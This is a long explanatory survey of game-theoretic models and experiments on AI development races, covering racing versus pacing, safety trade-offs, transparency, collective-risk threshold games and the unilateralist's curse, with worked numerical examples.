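In Katzke and Futerman's example, the decision to build a superintelligence depends heavily on what the rival is expected to do. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build. If it thought China less than 10% likely to build, it would hold back. With the original odds, it would also hold back if it considered losing control more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance, assuming that a Chinese project would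 carry the same 10% risk.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion by changing the payoffs one at a time. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind, where T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. They then lower P to 1 because a joint race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. This makes a joint race worse, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma because T is still above R.

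Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower T to 3, because being first may not bring dominance. A country might need a long lead to dominate, and its rivals could prevent that by stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could create such a lead, but they argue that it would also make it harder for anyone to stay in control.

If T equals R, they say, racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival should race. Their argument works only if R is clearly above T. They give reasons to think it is, including that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance and that cooperation has its own benefits, such as joint research on safety.

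They take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that holding back makes a rival less likely to. This assumes that the rival can see and respond to the country's choice, which it can't do in a single round where both sides choose without seeing the other's choice. If restraint is visible, it can be the better choice even with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. In the RAND model with c = 10, if the rival is certain to accelerate when the country does, the country does better by holding back if that makes the rival more than 62% likely to hold back too. However, a rival with the same payoffs would still gain by accelerating, unless it feared retaliation later. Visible restraint is more likely to work on a rival that would race only out of fear.

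That may describe the present situation, despite talk of an AI race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are already racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race and no clear public sign that China is trying to reach it first. They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep saying that a race is under way.

Some supporters of racing think it would make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could spend part of it on safety and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan would work only if China did not attack while falling behind and later accepted American terms at a tolerable cost. The United States would also have to use its lead for safety, which they doubt the Trump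 administration would do.

### When holding back has its own costs

The build-or-not model gives joint restraint a value of 0, as if a pause had no downsides. But a pause could delay cures and economic growth. It could also slow research on making AI do what its designers intend, if that research needs more advanced systems to study.

If a joint pause lowers each side's payoff by k, the threshold for restraint becomes (W + k)/(W + |D|). With W = 10, D = −90 and k = 5, the threshold rises from a 10% chance of disaster to 15%. With the same values, if the chance of disaster is below about 5.6%, both sides prefer a joint race to a joint pause, so the game is deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

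Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that more advanced systems may help safety research, but they argue that a race wastes much of this benefit. Faster development leaves researchers less time with each generation of AI. Tests for dangerous abilities are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails them. Laws and international agreements also take time, however good the technology gets. If slowing down improves AI safety enough, k is negative and the threshold falls below 10%.

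### When a second racer adds to the danger

The shared cost cancels completely only if one racer creates as much danger as two, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. If a joint race is more dangerous than a lone one, the extra danger does not cancel, because a country can avoid it by staying out. With the numbers above, a country should hold back against a racing rival once the extra cost exceeds 16. Above that threshold, the game is chicken if a lone race costs 10, and each side may still hope that the other will yield. If a lone race costs 25, the game is harmony, and both hold back.

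*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in its model. Each state either races or "pauses", which here means putting safety first while keeping some chance of winning. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while one that wins after pausing causes no disaster. Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about which will win at a given pace.

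If the rival pauses, a state that races raises its chance of winning safely from 50% to 69%, but creates a 12% chance of a disastrous loss of control. Pausing is better if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival races, racing too raises the state's chance of winning safely from 18% to about 43%, and raises the chance of losing control only from 12% to 15%. Pausing is then better only if losing control is at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. So a severe enough danger can deter a state from racing even when its rival races.

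This result depends on the pausing state having some chance of finishing first. If it had none, the risk would be 15% whether or not it joined the race, so the danger would again cancel out.

Unequal rivals may respond differently to the same danger. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both moved at the same pace, and losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader then pauses whether or not the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races because that is its best chance of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion."

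### When rivals disagree about the danger

The analysis so far assumes that both sides agree on the odds of disaster. In practice, a developer may think its own work is safer than its rival's. Tan shows that the size of the disaster, |D|, then matters again, but a larger disaster strengthens that developer's incentive to deploy first rather than weakening it. The extra incentive, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", equals |D| multiplied by the difference between the two perceived risks.

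If D is −90 and a developer puts its own risk at 20% and its rival's at 30%, the premium is 9. With a deployment cost of 1, the developer would rather deploy first even if success were worth nothing, because it expects the rival to do more harm. Both developers can reason this way at once, and each tries more urgently to get ahead the more it fears a disaster.

Rivals can also disagree about how dangerous the technology is, whoever builds it. In the build-or-not model with W = 10, L = −10 and D = −90, suppose one side puts the chance of disaster at 20% and the other at 5%. The cautious side wants to hold back if its rival will. The optimistic side expects to gain 5 by building alone, so it builds. If the cautious side anticipates this, it builds too, and expects −18 instead of the 0 it would get if both held back. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious party may decide the outcome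 for everyone in this way.

Reassurance would not change the optimistic side's choice. Joint restraint would need either a penalty worth more than 5 to that side or evidence that raised its estimate above 10%.

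## What makes rivals speed up or slow down during a race?

In most of the models so far, each side either races or holds back. Real developers can also choose how much safety to give up for speed, and change course as they learn how their rivals are doing. Their choices depend partly on how much they would mind losing and on what they know about one another's progress.

### Trading safety for speed

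Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

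A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity. When e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. (Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.) All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to that team, so it gains εse/μ. But it also loses ε/n, because its AI is now more likely to fail in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

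s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if μ/(en) is above 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they dislike each other more. They take more precautions when μ is large, because cutting corners rarely makes up for a wide difference in capability.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

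| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity (e) never increases the danger in this model. Adding teams usually increases it, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

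### Why it can be dangerous to know a rival's progress

A team that knows only its own capability can be careful if that capability is high, because it will probably win anyway. The winner is then likely to have taken risks only if every team is weak. When the teams know everyone's capability, a close race is dangerous even between two very capable teams.

Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and has a safety level of s. To overtake it, the runner-up must lower its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

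s ≤ Δ/e.

If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the lead is 1 or more, the leader does not need to reduce safety.

More information sometimes lowers the risk. With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each also knows the other's. Close rivals cut corners when they know each other's capabilities, but a team that knows it is far behind may stop competing.

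The balance between these effects depends on how much luck there is in the race. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, instead give a state with score k₁ a chance of beating a state with score k₂ equal to

1/(1 + exp[−m(k₁ − k₂)]).

The parameter m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, and an 88% chance if m is 20. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous because a small sacrifice of safety then raises the chance of winning by more. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6.

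The danger also grows if the eventual loser's tests can cause a disaster. Each state's own precautions then do less to protect it, so it has less reason to take them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, perhaps hoping the United States would give up. The US Air Force already believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Americans built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have slowed this race. By contrast, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, everyone could see that it was slightly ahead in space, and President Eisenhower sped up an American satellite programme he had not treated as urgent.

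These cases fit the model's account of when states hurry. They are weaker evidence about safety, because a state can build more missiles without building them carelessly.

### When a laggard gambles

A state that falls behind can give up, try to catch up, or deploy its technology before knowing how to make it safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that unsafe deployment is most likely when the rivals are highly hostile and the laggard is not too far behind.

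For example, suppose the payoffs are again 1 for winning, 1 − e for losing and 0 for a disaster. The laggard has an unfinished system that would win the race 30% of the time and cause a disaster 20% of the time. The other 50% of the time, it would fail harmlessly and the leader would win safely. Waiting is worth 1 − e to the laggard, and deploying is worth 0.3 + 0.5(1 − e), so deploying is better if e is above 0.4. If the laggard is so far behind that its system would win only 5% of the time, with the same risk of disaster, deploying is better only if e is above 0.8.

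At e = 0.6, the stronger laggard uses the risky technology while still behind, and the weaker one waits. If the stronger one could catch up first, it might have the same chance of winning with much less danger, because it would understand the technology better. This is why Stafford and colleagues find that the shared risk can fall when a capable, hostile laggard catches up. They also find that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile uses the risky technology only if it catches up. Narrowing the gap can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous.

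Their model also gives a reason for caution about safety research. If rivals are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies somewhat safer may tempt them to start, an effect called risk compensation. In the earlier build-or-not model, both sides held back only if the chance of disaster was above 10%. Suppose they are holding back because the chance is 12%, and research lowers it to 8%. Each side would now gain by building, so the actual danger rises from zero to 8%. If both were already building, the same research would have made everyone safer.

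### Racing and pacing

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side sets its safety level once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. They ask when such firms would keep AI development to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. This question became more pressing in September 2026, when several heads of AI companies called for pacing.

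At each moment, a firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, so a firm that races for two years and then pauses for one gains 2 units. The frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. It represents things such as the state of AI safety research.

A disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters arrive, stays the same or grows as the frontier moves further above the threshold. Pausing does not remove the danger until the threshold catches up with the frontier.

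A firm with capability A₁ and a rival with capability A₂ earns profits at the rate exp(αA₁ − βA₂). Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r above α − β.

Suppose both firms start on the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant λ. If both pace themselves by moving at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no danger. If both race, their profits grow at α − β until a disaster ends them. For each unit of current profit, the two options are worth

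- 1/[r − g(α − β)] if both pace
- 1/[r − (α − β) + λ] if both race.

Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

For example, if g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04 a year, the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 a year. Racing makes profits grow by 4% a year instead of 2%, and a hazard of 2% a year cancels the difference. If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

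This comparison shows what the firms would prefer if they could choose together. To find out what each would do alone, Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy always moves at full speed. A firm that follows the pacing strategy adjusts to where it is:

- If the firms are tied below the threshold, it races until it reaches the threshold and then moves at speed g.
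- If they are tied slightly above the threshold, it pauses until safety catches up. If they are too far above, it races.
- If it is behind, it races until it catches up.
- If it is ahead, it may race a little further before it slows or pauses to let its rival catch up. If safety is too far behind, it never stops.

So even firms willing to pace will not always do so. With r = 0.05, a constant hazard of 3% and the other numbers as before, two tied firms will wait at most about 6.4 years for safety to catch up. If the wait would be longer, they prefer to race despite the danger.

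Whether each strategy is stable depends on the effective hazard. The table also assumes that α = 0.10 and β = 0.06, which keeps their difference at 0.04.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Stable strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 2% a year | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 2% to 5% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 5% a year | Only pacing |

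When the hazard is below 2%, a firm that races gets at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does. Permanent pacing is worth less than that, so neither firm will settle for it.

Between 2% and 5%, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects of its rival. A leader on the threshold can gain by waiting if the rival will slow down once it catches up, but if the rival will race regardless, waiting only gives away the lead. Both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone, much as in a stag hunt.

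When the hazard exceeds 5% a year, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down even if its rival always races. Slowing down costs the leader (1 − g)α in profit growth, or 5% a year, but avoids the larger hazard until the rival catches up. The rival's effect on profits, β, doesn't affect the choice because the rival advances at the same speed either way. Only a leader can avoid the danger this way. If the firms are tied, a racing rival will push the frontier past the threshold even if the other firm slows down.

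These cutoffs describe the risk the firms would tolerate, which may be far more than the public would. With a constant hazard of 1.9% a year, racing is still stable and pacing is not, even though 30 years of racing would carry a 43% chance of disaster. The firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to others.

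Safety research can make the firms speed up or slow down. If it makes the threshold rise faster, pacing becomes easier because the firms give up less growth. With a constant hazard, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers one cutoff from 2% to 0.4% and the other from 5% to 1%. But if the research only reduces the hazard of being above the threshold, racing becomes more attractive, which is another example of risk compensation.

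The model leaves out some things that would make pacing harder. Its firms know exactly where the threshold is, whereas real rivals might disagree about whether one of them had crossed it. Its race also has no finish line, so neither firm can win outright and end retaliation.

### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

AI companies often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until the company deploys the capability, its rival cannot see it, and it brings neither profit nor danger.

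A firm that secretly races for the whole lag gains a lead of (1 − g)L over a rival that is pacing. Once the rival finds out, it can race too, but it cannot close the gap because both firms have the same top speed. The cheat keeps its extra profits until a disaster happens. A longer lag makes cheating more attractive because it produces a larger lead.

When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, pacing can therefore survive only if the lag is short enough. In the example above, with a constant hazard of 3% a year, it can survive a lag of nearly 12 years. At 2.1%, just above the lower cutoff, the longest lag it can survive is about 13 months. Below 2% no lag is short enough, and above 5% pacing can survive any lag. But joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so a short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

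Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator track it. The case for doing so is stronger if models can do harm before deployment, because keeping a lead secret would then also hide some of the danger.

Transparency helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms can watch for cheating and speed up if they see it, which makes holding back less risky. Armstrong and colleagues' teams, by contrast, cannot respond to what the others do. When they learn that a rival is close, they can only compete harder, so they can be safer when they know less about each other. Transparency is therefore most useful while rivals still have time to react and, as Tan warned, may backfire near the end of a race.

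### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people in a race behave this way by asking participants online to play rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 if the other player chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other chose Unsafe. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

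Anyone who won or tied then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. For example, a player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20% risk.

Two players who always choose Safe expect 59 points each: half the prize, plus 1 point in each of nine rounds. Two who always choose Unsafe expect 68 points each if there is no setback, or 68(1 − p) when the maximum risk is p. Joint unsafe play is therefore worse than joint safe play only if

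p > 1 − 59/68 ≈ 13%.

The experiment's payoffs also give the results when one player is always safe and the other always unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Both safe (R) | Both unsafe (P) | Unsafe alone (T) | Safe alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

If players had to choose one move for the whole race, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma only when the maximum risk was between about 13% and 51%, a range none of the groups faced. But players could switch moves between rounds, which brought back the temptation to cheat. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and one player always chooses Safe in a nine-round race. The other can win by half a step by choosing Unsafe once, which carries only a 10% risk of a setback and raises their expected score from 59 points to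 99.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people in the 90% and 60% groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%. That difference makes sense, since two players in that group did better if both were unsafe.

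The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to copy their opponent. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The link was weaker, and just short of statistical significance, in an analysis that accounted for lasting differences between pairs, so those differences may explain part of it.

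The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one version of the analysis, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe right after both players had chosen Safe. This result was barely significant, and it lost significance when players' first moves were left out. Every group faced a rival under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition.

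The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can show that many people will choose a faster, riskier option even when they alone would suffer if it went wrong. If others bore part of the harm, self-interest would give people even less reason to be careful, though some might hold back to avoid hurting others.

The experiment cannot show how people would act if one player's setback ruined both, because players in this game could avoid the danger by losing. Someone who starts with Safe and then copies an opponent who always chooses Unsafe stays half a step behind and never risks a setback. In a shared catastrophe, the loser would suffer too, so a player might rush to stop a more reckless rival from winning, or might give up on safety because the rival had already put both of them in danger. Players in the experiment had neither reason to choose Unsafe.

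## What changes when many parties share one risk?

Most of the races so far had two sides. When dozens of countries or companies share a risk, each one's restraint does less to reduce it, and retaliation against one that cheats also hurts those that kept their word. More parties could also cause a disaster by mistake.

### How one party's share shrinks

Suppose a party loses 10 units by holding back and prevents 40 units of harm that would have fallen equally on all n parties. That party gets only 40/n of the benefit.

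| Number of parties | Own share of the benefit | Net result of one party's own restraint | Net result for each if all hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | +10 | +30 |
| 5 | 8 | −2 | +30 |
| 10 | 4 | −6 | +30 |
| 100 | 0.4 | −9.6 | +30 |

Two parties hold back out of self-interest, but five or more face a many-player prisoner's dilemma, which Thomas Schelling analysed in the 1970s. Dasdan (2026) notes in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that the temptation to defect grows with the number of parties only if the total harm from each defection stays fixed. A catastrophe that kills everyone is different because each party stands to lose everything, no matter how many others there are. In that case, adding parties reduces the chance that one party's restraint will decide whether the catastrophe happens.

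Repetition can still sustain cooperation. If everyone in this example plays grim trigger, the probability of another round must be at least 0.17 with ten parties and 0.24 with a hundred. But under grim trigger, one defection ends cooperation for everyone. If each party has a 1% chance of defecting by accident in each round, a round passes without a mistake 98% of the time with two parties and only 37% with a hundred.

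### How a threshold can help

If a disaster happens only when joint efforts fall below a certain level, one party's contribution can again decide whether it happens. Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008). Students played in groups of six, and each student started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account reached €120, all six kept their remaining money. Otherwise, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it, depending on the group.

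| Chance of loss below the target | Average payoff if nobody gives | Payoff if everyone gives €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The groups were right not to pay for the target when the risk of loss was 10%. When the risk was 90%, half the groups failed to reach the target, even though success would have left each member with five times as much as giving nothing.

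*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) works out the equilibria of this game. In one, nobody gives anything, because no player can reach €120 alone. In the others, the group gives exactly €120 and no member gives more than €40 times the chance of loss. These cooperative equilibria exist only when that chance is at least 50%, so above 50% the game is much like a stag hunt.

Huynh and colleagues also had five commercial language models play the game. Four gave about a fair share at every level of risk above zero, and four of the five gave money even when there was no risk and giving could only cost them. Their cooperation was therefore poor evidence that they were responding to the danger. Groups that aimed for exactly the target often failed when one partner stopped giving in the last round.

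### Why it matters whether players know the threshold

Real thresholds are rarely as clear as €120. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know where the threshold is. In the experiment, 400 students played in groups of ten, and each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

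When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, an equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine members bought their shares, a player who bought none would save €6 but trigger the €15 loss. Eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the other two, one member gave far less than they had pledged. Groups did no worse when the size of the loss was uncertain. All ten avoided it when it could be anything from €10 to €20.

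The result changed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each extra chip raises the chance of safety by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05, so a €1 chip returns only €0.20 to the person who buys it. It is worth €2 to the group. The group would do best to buy all 200 chips, but each member would rather leave the €1 chips to others.

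None of the 20 groups facing an uncertain threshold avoided the loss, and 16 of them bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it. On average, the 20 groups proposed higher targets than the groups that knew the threshold (about 167 chips, compared with 150), but bought only about half as many.

How much uncertainty is too much? If the loss is X, an expensive chip costs c, and each chip pays its buyer b, cooperation is an equilibrium only when the range of possible thresholds is no wider than

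X/(c − b) = 15/0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested ranges on both sides of this line.

| Possible thresholds | Predicted result | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Cooperation possible | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | Cooperation possible | 4 of 10 | 80% |
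| 140–160 | Collapse | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | Collapse | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | Collapse | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results, so the new evidence is in the middle three. In the second row, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. Cooperation therefore fell sharply at about the predicted point, though it was already weaker just before it.

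Recent experiments support the main finding but qualify it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a version of Milinski's game. Ninety per cent of groups raised $120 when they knew this was the threshold, compared with 30% when it could be anything from $0 to $240. Other groups started with that range and learned a narrower one halfway through. A range of $84 to $156 made little difference. A range of $108 to $132 raised the share reaching $120 to 70%, but with ten groups per condition the improvement was not statistically significant. Only 20% of those groups raised the $132 needed to guarantee safety, which would have cost each player $22 out of $40.

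In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell report a later experiment with 750 people. Uncertainty did not significantly reduce contributions when the average threshold was low. They suggest that the range of possible thresholds was too narrow to have the usual effect. With a higher threshold of 150 tokens, only 64% of groups reached it when they knew exactly where it was, and 28% reached that level under uncertainty.

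At the high threshold, the fair share for each of five players was 30 of their 40 tokens, and a group that missed the threshold lost 90% of whatever its members had left. A player who gave 30 would end with 10 tokens if the group succeeded and 1 if it failed, while one who gave nothing to a failing group would end with 4. Giving a fair share was therefore worthwhile only if it gave the group at least a one-in-three chance of success, compared with one in nine for a threshold of 100 tokens. Players can know the threshold without knowing whether the others will contribute.

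Researchers disagree about whether warnings about thresholds help at all. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that climate tipping points are too uncertain and abstract to trigger action. But Hurlstone and colleagues point out that people in earlier experiments contributed more with an uncertain threshold than with none. Both claims can be true, since an uncertain threshold may prompt some effort but not enough.

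Fear of crossing a safety threshold could hold back the firms Fudenberg and Koh describe, but it may not restrain developers who know only that the threshold lies somewhere within a wide range.

### Risk perception and small groups

People may also learn to cooperate by copying others who do well. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons*, modelled a population whose members play in random groups of N and tend to copy those who earn more. Cooperators give up a fraction c of their money. If a group has fewer than M cooperators, its members lose their money with probability r.

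A person does better by cooperating than by defecting only if the chance that the rest of the group is exactly one cooperator short is greater than c/r. Suppose groups of six need three cooperators and c is 10%. If failure always brings the loss (r = 100%), cooperation dies out when fewer than about 12% of people cooperate at the start, and otherwise settles at about 74%. If the risk is 50%, these figures become about 20% and 63%. If it is 25%, cooperation always dies out in a large population. Cooperation therefore lasts only if people see the risk as high and enough of them cooperate at the start. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* adds that perceived risk will probably change as countries change their policies.

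Small groups do better because each member's choice is more likely to determine whether the group gets enough cooperators. In a group of four that needs two cooperators, that chance can reach 44%. In a group of 48 that needs 24, it never exceeds about 12%. Santos and Pacheco conclude that many local agreements may work better than one world summit.

This advice is limited because, in their model, a group that meets its own threshold is safe whatever other groups do. A regional agreement cannot protect its members from a pandemic or a runaway technology that starts elsewhere unless it also changes what outsiders do.

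The small groups also need to belong to a larger population. Within any one group, the member who gives least keeps the most, so copying the top earner spreads free-riding. Huynh and colleagues simulated this kind of copying among their language models. When the population was a single six-member group, copying favoured the model that gave least. In larger populations with moderate or high risk, the model that gave exactly its fair share did best, because members of successful groups could earn more than free riders in failed ones.

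### The unilateralist's curse

A group can come to harm even when every member wants what is best for everyone, not just for itself. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider acts that any one party can carry out alone, such as publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus. Each party estimates whether the act would do more good than harm. If the act is harmful, the most optimistic party is the most likely to misjudge it, and that party can go ahead without the others' agreement.

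If each of n parties independently misjudges a harmful act as safe with probability e, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − e)^n.

If each party independently has a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 40% for ten parties, 64% for twenty and 92% for fifty. If they all rely on the same evidence, their errors are likely to coincide, and the chance rises more slowly as more parties are added.

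Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. The case of Joseph Rotblat is less clear. Rotblat, a physicist, realised in 1939 that uranium might make an extremely powerful bomb, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues, which helped to start the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat.

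The same problem can block good acts when every party has a veto. If a treaty needs twenty ratifications and each country has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that at least one will block it is 64%. A majority vote makes both errors less likely. If each of five parties has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking a harmful act is good, the chance that the act goes ahead is 58% when anyone can act alone and about 3% when three must agree.

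When a vote is impractical, each party can allow for the chance that its own estimate is the most optimistic. Suppose acts are as likely to be good as bad, and the typical error in estimating their value is as large as the real differences between them. A lone decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, in units of the typical error, each of two parties should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on one above 1.

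*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the related criticism that people often treat the curse as a flaw of all collective action, when it mainly affects those who ignore their own fallibility. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends acting alone. The model assumes that errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. If a group instead shares a bias against useful acts, a dissenter may be the only member who is right.

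### Which remedy fits which failure

A penalty can stop a party that knowingly defects for gain when better evidence will not. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer by restricting trade with countries that did not join. Technical standards can also encourage cooperation if they become more valuable to each country as others adopt them, as happened with tanker rules that limited oil spills.

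Promises can help when the only obstacle to cooperation is that the parties doubt one another. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which rich players began by giving nothing while poor players gave the maximum. Groups were much more successful when everyone could announce what they planned to give, because the rich players could promise to make up the difference and the poor players believed them.

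Penalties are less reliable against the unilateralist's curse, because someone who believes that an act will help the world may accept the penalty. Sharing evidence is a better start, though it may itself be dangerous. If the parties still disagree, they can leave the decision to one of them or to an institution. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, note that even letting the tallest person decide would work, since one person's errors need not be biased towards action. They prefer established laws and customs. For example, after two studies raised fears that they could help bioweapons developers, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that others could misuse.

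The two failures can be hard to tell apart, because a company that would profit from a product also has a motive to believe it is safe. Approval by someone with no stake in the product guards against both, as long as every party able to release it must seek that approval.

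## When have rivals held back a dangerous technology?
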